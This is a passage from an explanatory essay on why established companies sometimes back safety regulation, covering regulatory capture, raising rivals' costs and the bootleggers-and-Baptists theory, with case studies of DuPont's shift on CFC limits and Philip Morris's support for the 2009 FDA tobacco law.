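# When Incumbent Industries Support Rather Than Resist Safety Regulation

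## Why a company might want to be regulated

Safety regulations are government rules that make companies limit the harm their products and operations do. Companies usually oppose new ones because complying costs money and most of the benefit goes to other people, but there are well-documented exceptions. American meat packers and aircraft makers asked for government inspection, the cigarette maker Philip Morris backed the 2009 federal law on tobacco, and since 2023 several developers of advanced artificial intelligence have called for rules on their own work. Most of these companies were incumbents, meaning firms already established in a market.

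Economists have explained companies' support for regulation since at least the 1970s, mostly in terms of profit. A rule that costs a firm money may cost its competitors more, or may prevent something worse. Political scientists warn that a company's public position can be a poor guide to what its managers want.

### Stigler's market for regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". In his account, the state has the power to coerce, which no private citizen has, and an industry that would profit from that power can obtain it from a political party in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign money. Many economists once assumed instead that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as pollution or monopoly, in which private dealings leave the public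 worse off.

Stigler listed four things an industry might ask for: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. Cash is less attractive than it looks because new firms will enter the industry to share it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. He thought refiners would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refinery. Control over entry avoids this problem by keeping new firms out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

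Some of Stigler's cases superficially resemble safety rules. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, and one could defend such limits as protection for the roads. But protecting roads doesn't seem to explain why Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

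Voters tolerate such favours because each voter loses only a little from any one of them and would spend more on learning about it than it costs him. The industry, by contrast, has a great deal at stake and few members to organise. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson (ProMarket, 2021). Stigler did not think that every industry gets what it wants, and he noticed that politics can favour small firms. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent.

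Later writers called this "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator or a law serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. They also think his "as a rule" is too strong. Industry fought the new environmental and consumer rules of the period, often without success. Within a decade or so, Washington had also deregulated airlines and trucking, which is odd if incumbents had secured those regulations to keep competitors out.

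A milder version of the theory is more useful for safety rules. The economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still favour big firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can afford this far more easily than a small innovator. The same goes for the American banking rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks disappeared.

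### Raising rivals' costs

A safety rule rarely costs every firm in an industry the same, though Stigler mostly wrote as if an industry had one interest. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a firm gains from that difference. Writing about antitrust law, they compared raising a rival's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up and then tries to recover the money. Raising a rival's costs is a better tactic in several ways. The firm need not take a loss first or have more money than its rival. The rival need not close, since higher costs make it cut its output straight away, and the firm can then raise its price or take more of the market. Salop and Scheffman observed that a compulsory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

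In their model one dominant firm faces a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. The tactic pays if the price the dominant firm can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. That price rise is

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

where ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price, εₛ how strongly the fringe's output responds to price, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If buyers will pay almost anything, ε is close to zero and the price rises by the whole of ΔMC. If buyers can easily do without the product, the price hardly moves and the tactic fails.

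Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, extended the argument to government rules. They wrote that it makes no analytical difference whether a firm raises its rivals' costs by private means or through the state. They also found that a rule that falls mainly on marginal units, the most expensive ones still produced, can raise the profits of a whole industry, including firms whose costs it increases. This is because the market price depends on the cost of those marginal units, while a firm's own burden depends on its average cost. Such a rule has the same effect as an agreement to restrict output, which competing firms could not make among themselves.

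### An invented example

Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the early models dealt mainly with costs that vary with output. For safety rules, the more important distinction is often between fixed and per-unit compliance costs. A fixed cost, such as a testing laboratory, is about the same whatever the firm's output, while a per-unit cost, such as a tax per packet, is incurred on every unit sold.

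Suppose a large firm sells 70 million units a year and three small firms sell 10 million each, all at a margin of $1 a unit. The government is considering two rules, one that would cost every firm $12 million a year and one that would cost 12 cents a unit.

| | No rule | $12 million per firm | 12 cents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm's yearly profit | $70 million | $58 million, plus $1 for each sale it captures | $61.6 million |
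| Each small firm's yearly profit | $10 million | A loss of $2 million, so it closes | $8.8 million |

Under the fixed cost the small firms close and leave 30 million units of sales behind. The large firm has paid $12 million, so it comes out ahead if it picks up more than 12 million of those units, which is 40 percent. In general the large firm gains when

share captured × rivals' lost sales × margin > compliance cost

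or here, share × 30 million × $1 > $12 million. If it captures half it is $3 million better off, and if it captures everything, $18 million.

The per-unit rule drives no firm out of the market, and no sales shift between firms. All four firms lose 12 percent of their profit and oppose the rule. At 12 cents per unit, compliance costs $12 million on 100 million units. The surviving firm spends the same amount under the fixed rule, but it might support that rule.

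The large firm may even prefer the stricter of two rules. At a fixed cost of $9 million, the small firms would survive with $1 million of profit each, and the large firm would lose $9 million. It gains only if the cost is above $10 million, which would put its rivals out of business, but below the value of the sales it takes over. Economists have since used lobbying records to test the general prediction that larger firms are more willing to support costly rules.

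This arithmetic holds prices fixed, but a firm that had lost all its competitors would probably charge more. A rise of about 17 cents on its existing 70 million units would cover the $12 million without any captured sales, as long as its buyers stayed. Under the per-unit rule, too, the price might rise and pass part of the cost on to customers. The arithmetic also ignores how others might respond. The small firms might merge, pay the $12 million once and earn $18 million between them, or legislators might exempt them. The large firm's gain would also attract newcomers. *Extending the economic theory of regulation to the form of policy* (Rasmusen and Zupan, 1991) illustrates the importance of entry with a numerical model in which a monopolist earns 8 and faces ten potential entrants. If they can enter freely, competition pushes the price down to cost and the monopolist's profit to zero. A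 subsidy or a government purchase of the product does not prevent this, but a barrier to entry does. The fixed cost in the invented example is a partial barrier, since a newcomer would have to sell more than 12 million units to make a profit, which would stop a start-up but not another very large firm.

### Baptists and bootleggers

A firm that wants a legislature to close its competitors would fail if it asked outright, so it needs a better argument and usually someone else to make it. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he was more surprised to find that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in eliminating them.

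His explanation takes its name from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also wanted them because the laws removed their legal competition for one day a week.

The Baptists supply a public reason for the rule, which lets a politician vote for it with a clear conscience. They then monitor its enforcement, without which the bootleggers would earn nothing. The bootleggers pass some of their expected profits to politicians. According to Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), neither group's contribution is enough alone. The two groups need not like each other or even talk. Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) describes four arrangements that Yandle later distinguished with his grandson Adam Smith: the bootleggers may make the moral argument themselves, work separately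 towards the same end, actively support the Baptists, or leave the government to coordinate everyone. Critics have called advocates of AI safety Baptists in this sense, but the label does not imply anything about whether the danger is real.

The partners disagree about details that affect profits. A Baptist might welcome a ban on drinking on Sundays, while a bootlegger wants only a ban on selling. Because these details matter to firms, Yandle expects such coalitions to produce uniform technical rules, which prescribe particular equipment, and to avoid taxes on the harm. Under a tax, every firm, including existing ones, pays for each unit of pollution, much like the 12 cents in the example. A technical standard can be stricter for new plants than for existing ones, which protects the owners of existing plants. It is especially welcome to a firm that already uses the equipment or holds the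 patent. A performance standard, which sets a target and lets each firm choose how to meet it, would favor whichever competitor met it at the lowest cost.

Regulators and environmental groups have their own reasons to accept such regulation. Regulators find a simple, uniform rule easier to enforce and harder to get wrong. Environmental groups would rather lobby for one federal law than work in 50 state capitals, and they find it easier to sue over a technical violation than to prove damage in court.

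Yandle's favourite case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required all new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers (devices that clean the exhaust gas), even if they burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because new plants could no longer avoid the expense by burning cleaner western coal. Dudley, who worked on waste rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, describes a similar case involving the Hazardous Waste Treatment Council, an association of waste-treatment companies. The council, which journalists cited as "the good industry", argued for standards based on technology rather than actual risk. A risk-based standard would have let some waste go untreated, which would have meant less business for the council's members. The agency eventually banned the disposal of untreated hazardous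 waste on land.

Yandle and Dudley picked these stories because they fit the pattern. Nearly every rule with a moral case behind it also profits somebody, and Yandle himself writes that bootleggers and Baptists are everywhere. Finding both behind a rule is therefore not enough to show whether the bootleggers made any difference.

### Other reasons to ask for a rule

Companies can also profit from regulation in ways other than squeezing smaller rivals. A firm may sell a substitute for what the government restricts, as the waste-treatment companies did. Yandle reports that the timber company Weyerhaeuser profited from protection for the northern spotted owl. It restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, while the rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and raised lumber prices.

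Companies may also want regulation because judges and juries are hard to predict. A company facing lawsuits may accept a strict rule if the same law caps the damages it can owe or protects it from liability once it has complied. A company that sells one product nationwide and faces conflicting state laws may ask for a federal rule, chiefly because a federal law can override, or preempt, the state ones.

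Companies sometimes want regulation because their customers cannot judge safety for themselves. If buyers cannot tell safe meat from dangerous meat, one packer's scandal hurts all the others, and a government inspector's stamp is worth more than any company's assurance. Foreign competition can lead firms to oppose regulation or to support it. A domestic rule may leave them at a disadvantage against foreign firms that are exempt, which gives them an obvious reason to ask for the rule to be extended abroad. But *Enemy of My Enemy*, a study of climate policy, argues that regulation moves market share towards firms that can adapt cheaply, and that firms under pressure from imports or competing for exports may sometimes prefer strict rules.

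Finally, managers may believe that their product is dangerous. A company that pays for safety can lose business to competitors that do not, so managers who sincerely want to reduce the danger have reason to want a rule that binds every company. This motive is hard to distinguish from several of the selfish ones because it leads to much the same lobbying.

### What "support" can mean

When a company announces that it supports regulation, at least three different things may be going on.

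A company may prefer the rule to no rule, as the large firm in the example does if it expects to capture more than 40 percent of its rivals' sales.

A company may give a rule second-best support, meaning that it would prefer no rule but expects a worse one. Suppose the same firm expects to capture nothing, so that the $12 million rule would cut its profit from $70 million to $58 million. If the legislature is about to impose a tax of 30 cents a unit, which would leave the firm with $49 million, it will back the $12 million rule and may appear enthusiastic about it. *The “Problem of Preferences”*, a study of business groups and Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, discusses a long debate about why businesses so often endorse new social programmes just before they pass. The businesses may have wanted the programmes all along, or they may have seen that they were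 going to lose.

A company may also endorse a rule in public while its lobbyists work to weaken it, for example by seeking a later start date or a narrower definition of who has to comply. The endorsement earns the company goodwill and a say in the details.

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, tries to predict whether a firm will oppose a rule, support it or hedge, based on whether the rule would help or hurt the firm and how much regulatory pressure the firm perceives. In *Breaking Ranks*, a study of business coalitions and climate policy, pressure from other companies also matters. It can lead a firm into what the study calls "strategic opposition", so a firm's public opposition is not fully reliable evidence of what it wants either.

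### How to tell what a company wanted

A company that profits from a rule did not necessarily want it for the profit or arrange its passage. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson identify two separate mistakes in drawing such conclusions. One is to get the company's preferences wrong. The other is to infer that the company had influence because the legislature did what the company wanted, when the legislature may have had its own reasons.

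Stigler's evidence on truck weight limits can be explained in two ways. He found that states where railways carried freight over longer distances allowed heavier trucks. He took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks competed with railways mainly on short hauls. Carrigan and Coglianese repeat an explanation that doesn't involve railway influence. States with long hauls may be thinly populated, so heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there.

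Salop and colleagues offer a partial test of a company's motive for supporting a rule: whether the rule could plausibly have raised rivals' costs and earned the company monopoly profits. If it could not, that motive can be ruled out. If it could, the test does not show that the company had that motive, because a rule can benefit consumers and some producers at once.

The best evidence of why a company supported regulation comes from its internal documents. A memo comparing the company's profit under rival bills, for example, can show whether it wanted the bill it backed or accepted it to avoid a worse one. But these documents tend to become public through lawsuits, so some companies leave a rich record and others almost none. They can also obscure motives, since an executive who cares about safety may still present regulation to colleagues as good business.

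When no documents show why a company supported a rule, the timing of its support helps explain the motive. A company that asks for a rule when no legislature is considering one isn't trying to avoid a stricter bill. If it supports a bill only after the bill has the votes, or loses interest once the threat of a stricter law has passed, it probably would have preferred no rule. Support that follows a new patent suggests that the company has a substitute to sell, unless new scientific findings came out in the same months, which sometimes happens.

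The amendments a company proposes also help to reveal its motives, because they concern who will pay for a rule, while its speeches concern the principle. A request to exempt existing plants, or to require a technology the company already owns, closely fits Yandle's bootlegger. Profit is a much weaker explanation when a company asks for stricter terms that would cost it more than its rivals, and keeps asking when nobody is threatening it with anything worse.

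## DuPont and the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. It opposed limits on CFCs for twelve years, then supported international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making them altogether. The evidence supports the view that DuPont had no full set of replacements ready but expected to compete well in making them. This is a weaker version of the usual account, in which DuPont supported a ban because it had a replacement to sell.

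### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors chose them as a refrigerant to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. DuPont, General Motors' partner, helped perfect the manufacturing process and sold CFCs under the name Freon. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how producers then promoted CFCs for one use after another. They propelled hairspray and deodorant out of cans, formed the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards.

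The stability that makes CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured them in the air and found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed what happens to them next. They drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃) and then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom:

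Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

This chemistry also narrowed the choice of replacements. A new refrigerant had to resemble a CFC closely enough to do the same job but contain less chlorine. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC), which does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine.

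### Twelve years of resistance

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). It responded to Molina and Rowland by asking regulators to wait two or three years for more research, some of which it funded with other producers. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

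In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Several large competitors followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols. The ban left American producers with more factories than they needed, and for more than a decade they could not raise their prices faster than inflation. Most European governments declined to follow, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because the United States acted alone.

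DuPont had meanwhile looked for replacements. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says the company spent some $70 million on this research in the second half of the decade, though a much lower figure of $3 million to $4 million a year is also cited.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits on CFCs beyond aerosols. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed the plan. The pressure then eased, as the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding the search for substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope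 to compete because they were more expensive".

DuPont cooperated on some environmental laws in these years, though it continued to resist rules aimed at its own products. Irving Shapiro, a lawyer who became chairman in 1974, thought that flat opposition usually produced a worse bill. Under him the company worked with Congress and the EPA on drafts of the 1976 law on toxic substances. In 1980 it broke with its trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites.

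### The change of 1986

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had been thinning severely every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole" or could yet prove that CFCs caused it, but it revived the demand for regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the atmospheric models of the time with rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. The company's assessment was that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

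By then EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont announced its support for international limits in September. Falkner writes that DuPont single-handedly broke the industry's united front, but Maxwell and Briscoe write that it first persuaded the Alliance to change its policy and waited for the Alliance to announce the change.

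What DuPont asked for was much milder than the rules that followed.

| | Limit on CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| DuPont's preference, 1986–87 | A freeze, with any phase-out spread over 20 to 30 years |
| EPA and environmental groups | A complete phase-out within ten years |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A cut of half by the end of the 1990s |
| London revision, 1990 | A complete phase-out by 2000 |
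| Copenhagen revision, 1992 | Most CFCs gone by 1996 |

DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol while still arguing that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. Maxwell and Briscoe say that it preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to a stricter American law with a faster timetable. To that extent, DuPont supported the treaty as a second-best option.

DuPont's position soon shifted again. Early in 1988 the company was still telling American senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists, whose only industry member was McFarland, reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, and it later gave 2000 as its target date.

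A DuPont executive told Congress that nobody that week had discussed how the decision would affect the company's finances. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that managers knew the panel's findings would speed up regulation anyway. The vice-president for external affairs also argued that if DuPont waited, another producer would announce first and get the credit. The executive's testimony may still be accurate, since DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes.

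### Why a treaty suited DuPont

CFCs were a small enough part of DuPont's business that the company could afford to give them up. They brought in 2.2 percent of its revenue in 1986, and probably a smaller share of its profits, because their profit margins were below the company's average.

DuPont expected replacements for CFCs to sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common types. Making them required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete. But no customer would pay the higher price while CFCs were available. A government limit on CFCs would create a market for the replacements. It would also raise rivals' costs, since small producers, especially in developing countries, could not easily make the new chemicals.

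Most of the cost would fall on the companies that used CFCs and then on their customers, who would hardly notice it. CFCs sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram in 1987, so even a tenfold price increase would add less than $16 for each kilogram in a new refrigerator or air conditioner. Users worried more about the equipment they already owned. American carmakers later warned that 140 million cars would still need CFCs for their air conditioning, and the government asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for an extra year.

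An American law alone would have given DuPont a smaller market over which to spread the cost of developing replacements, and it would have let European producers keep selling CFCs elsewhere, as they had after 1978. A treaty would bind the European producers too. American companies have sought the same advantage in campaigns over shrimp fishing and bribery. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, which made it hard for producers to escape the limits by moving abroad. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support depended on American officials ensuring that no provision gave the Europeans a competitive advantage.

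The European producers had not suffered a comparable loss in aerosols and were in less of a hurry. They suspected DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. In 1987 they reluctantly accepted a global limit, but only one high enough to let production keep growing. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, and Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as obstructive even after governments had signed it.

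Once the treaty was in place, ICI and Atochem began competing to develop substitutes, and the companies' choice of product affected what they wanted from regulators. DuPont and Atochem expanded HCFC production and also developed HFCs, while ICI moved more decisively into HFCs. Falkner attributes a reversal in the negotiations to these choices. In the 1980s the United States had pressed for stricter limits on CFCs than Europe would accept. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs, while the United States and France defended them. DuPont, which had hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, warned Congress not to assume that other technologies could replace them. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway and imposed a windfall profits tax on the remaining CFCs.

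### Did DuPont already have the substitutes?

Some opponents of the ban claimed that producers wanted it because their patents on CFCs were about to expire. DuPont officials denied that patent expiry had influenced them, and the original CFC patents had in fact expired in the 1940s, about four decades before DuPont changed its position.

A more plausible suspicion, which the European producers shared, is that DuPont had secretly developed patentable substitutes and then backed a treaty to create demand for them. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), the economist Dugoua tested the general claim that substitutes were ready before the treaty. She searched American patents and scientific articles for the names of 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least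 one. Few dated from before 1987, and both counts rose steeply afterwards.

A rise after 1987 could simply reflect a good decade for chemical research. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. From these she chose 28 whose patent counts had been moving in parallel with those of the substitutes before the treaty. Her estimate is a difference in differences:

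effect = (change in patents on substitutes) − (change in patents on comparison chemicals)

She also adjusted for the patents' subjects, using an algorithm that sorts texts by their vocabulary. With this adjustment, she found about 21 additional patents a year for each substitute from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400 percent over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Articles rose by more than 500 percent.

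One weakness of this method is that it treats the 14 molecules as independent, although many patents mention several of them. To address this, Dugoua combined the substitutes into one unit and compared it with a weighted average of pollutants, built to match its earlier history. The estimated increase in patents fell to about 135 percent, or 84 a year in total, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

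Dugoua tested for secrecy by looking at the timing of patent applications. A company that had been hiding finished inventions would have had good reason to patent them as soon as governments signed the treaty in September 1987, before a competitor did. That should have produced a burst of applications in the following months, but she found a gradual climb. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, a leading replacement for CFC-12, rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

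DuPont and another American producer, Allied, filed the most patents and were the quickest to start. In the weeks after the signing, both applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. But most of their patents date from after 1989. DuPont's research budget followed a similar path. The company revived its programme in 1986, then committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

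These figures make a secret breakthrough unlikely, but they don't explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had made limited progress on substitutes but supported a ban because it trusted its research laboratories to develop them before competitors did. Their account explains the timing and the preference for a treaty better than patent counts can. However, it relies partly on the help of DuPont officials, and they cite no internal comparison of the company's profits under different rules. They can show that DuPont understood the commercial advantages, but it is harder to say how much those advantages mattered compared with the ozone hole and the threat of an American law.

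Dugoua's comparison also has trouble separating causes. The evidence linking CFCs to the ozone hole became much stronger in the same months, and that news affected CFC substitutes but not benzene. To check whether public alarm was responsible, she looked at six substitutes with no consumer uses and found that patents on almost all of them also rose sharply. This makes consumer pressure a less likely explanation, but companies may still have read the science and expected tighter rules whatever the treaty said. Her estimate also includes the effects of later revisions and national laws, so it measures the combined effect of the regulation that began in Montreal.

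Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues the opposite, that progress on alternatives began long before the treaty and made political action easier. This is true of aerosols, where pumps, roll-ons and hydrocarbon propellants had replaced CFCs in America by the late 1970s. Dugoua accepts that such cuts were cheap, but the 14 molecules she studied were meant for refrigeration, foams and solvents, where CFCs were harder to replace.

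Her list therefore leaves out most of what eventually replaced CFCs. By 2017, only about 15 percent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to other fluorine compounds, according to Andersen and colleagues. For the rest, companies had switched to different technologies, contained the chemicals, or done without them. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to skip the cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute. If DuPont supported the treaty to gain a new market, it overestimated how much of that market it would get.

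### Methyl bromide

Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls the Montreal Protocol a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers and compares the CFC phase-out with the treaty's slow progress on methyl bromide. Strawberry and tomato growers were the main users of this ozone-depleting gas, which kills pests in soil. Governments brought it under the treaty in 1992. Its producers and American agricultural businesses strongly opposed a ban on economic grounds, and scientists, some of them connected with the industry, disagreed about whether the alternatives were good enough. The American government pressed for exemptions to protect its growers' market share.

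The wording of the exemptions made this easier. To keep using a CFC after the deadline, a country had to show that the use was essential to health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it had to show only that no feasible alternative existed and that losing the chemical would cause significant market disruption. Developed countries were supposed to end ordinary use of methyl bromide in 2005, but American growers were still using it under exemptions in 2010.

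The costs fell differently too. A refrigerator maker could pay several times more for refrigerant and barely change the price of the refrigerator. A strawberry grower who gave up methyl bromide risked losing part of the crop while competing with growers in Mexico, who could use it until 2015. This contrast fits the idea that industry accepts a ban more readily when it has a good substitute, but it is limited evidence because the growers and their critics disagreed about whether the substitutes for methyl bromide were good enough.

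### Hydrofluorocarbons

HFCs contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 a team of scientists published a paper estimating how much warming the world could avoid by cutting them. Andersen and colleagues credit that paper with motivating the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The wider group behind this research included McFarland, who had worked on DuPont's assessment 30 years earlier.

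Honeywell and Chemours, two leading American producers, supported the Kigali Amendment. Chemours had taken over DuPont's refrigerants business in 2015. Both companies held patents on hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), newer refrigerants that trap far less heat, and carmakers were already using one of them. Patents on substitutes therefore explain industry support for Kigali better than support for the Montreal Protocol, because the main substitutes came after that treaty.

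The same companies backed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. It requires the EPA to cut the supply of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. The agency gives companies free allowances to produce or import HFCs, mostly according to their past volumes, which favours established firms over newcomers. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022. American producers had a commercial reason to want its approval, since from 2033 the amendment restricts trade in HFCs with countries that have not joined it.

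The AIM Act and the amendment both limit the American supply of HFCs in 2026 to 60 percent of its baseline, and the next cut, to 30 percent, is due in 2029. The EPA also restricts the use of HFCs in new equipment. In 2025 it proposed giving companies more time to meet some of those restrictions, but the proposal left the national cap unchanged.

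## Philip Morris and the 2009 US tobacco law

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves medicines, authority to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and then sold about half of all American cigarettes, had lobbied for such a law for most of a decade. The next two largest manufacturers, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, fought it. In its internal documents, Philip Morris gave more weight to its reputation and its fear of harsher rules than to protecting its market lead, the motive critics alleged.

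### From lawsuits to lobbying

In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco on the grounds that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. They had a good argument that the FDA would have to ban all cigarettes, because it may approve a drug or device only if it is safe and effective, and no cigarette is. The Supreme Court ruled in March 2000 that Congress had never intended to give the FDA authority over tobacco.

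Meanwhile, the states were suing the tobacco manufacturers, chiefly to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1997 the two sides agreed on a national settlement that would have given the FDA limited authority over tobacco. Congress had to approve it, but the Senate took up a stricter bill instead and failed to pass it. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents. The companies also accepted limits on their marketing.

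Philip Morris began to reconsider its position before it had won in court. According to a summary by Anne Landman, a critic of the company, one of its lawyers, Mark Berlind, compared cigarettes with guns, alcohol, gambling and fatty food in a confidential 1998 paper. He found no case in which unelected officials could ban such a product or order major changes to make it less risky. He warned that FDA authority under the existing law could lead to "a new Prohibition", and recommended asking Congress for a different kind of regulation. The government would check that manufacturers added no further dangers and would tell smokers about the ones that remained, but adults could go on smoking.

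Soon after the Supreme Court's decision, Philip Morris announced that it favoured regulation.

### The motives in the documents

The 1998 settlement also opened the companies' files. For *Understanding Philip Morris’s pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), McDaniel and Malone searched Philip Morris documents from October 1998 onwards and found about 3,000 relevant ones.

Philip Morris mostly talked about predictability in public. It said in June 2000 that the industry would benefit from knowing what the rules were. The company then commissioned 12 focus groups, whose members found business reasons for supporting regulation more believable than moral ones. An internal memo concluded that the "core messages" should be stability, predictability and uniformity. Predictability may well have been a real motive, but the company also emphasized it because it sounded plausible.

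In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice-president, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company and end its isolation. Nearly half of Americans viewed the company unfavourably in the late 1990s, which hurt its share price, political influence and employees' morale. In one of its own polls, the unfavourable share fell from 50 to 35 percent when people learned that the company supported FDA regulation.

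Philip Morris also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one. Its support was therefore partly second-best, meaning that it backed a mild law to avoid a stricter one.

Legal protection also mattered to Philip Morris. A 1965 federal law stopped states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had read it as blocking some claims for damages. When Senate staff drafted an FDA bill that would have repealed this clause, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, promised to "do everything in our power to kill this bill". Philip Morris later cited its support for regulation as proof of reform when the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering. The company lost in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009, three weeks before Congress passed the tobacco law, which did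 not affect pending lawsuits.

McDaniel and Malone report no document in which executives said they wanted regulation in order to take or protect market share. But company lawyers noticed that their competitors' opposition was useful. One told a congressman it was "actually a good thing", because nobody could then call the bill pro-tobacco.

This silence is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the documents date from 2000 and 2001. The archive held only 115 from 2003 and none from 2004, when Philip Morris endorsed a much stricter bill. Its executives also had reason to expect that outsiders would one day read what they wrote, and they had little need to write down that limits on advertising favour famous brands, since this would be obvious to a market leader.

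### The bargain with the health groups

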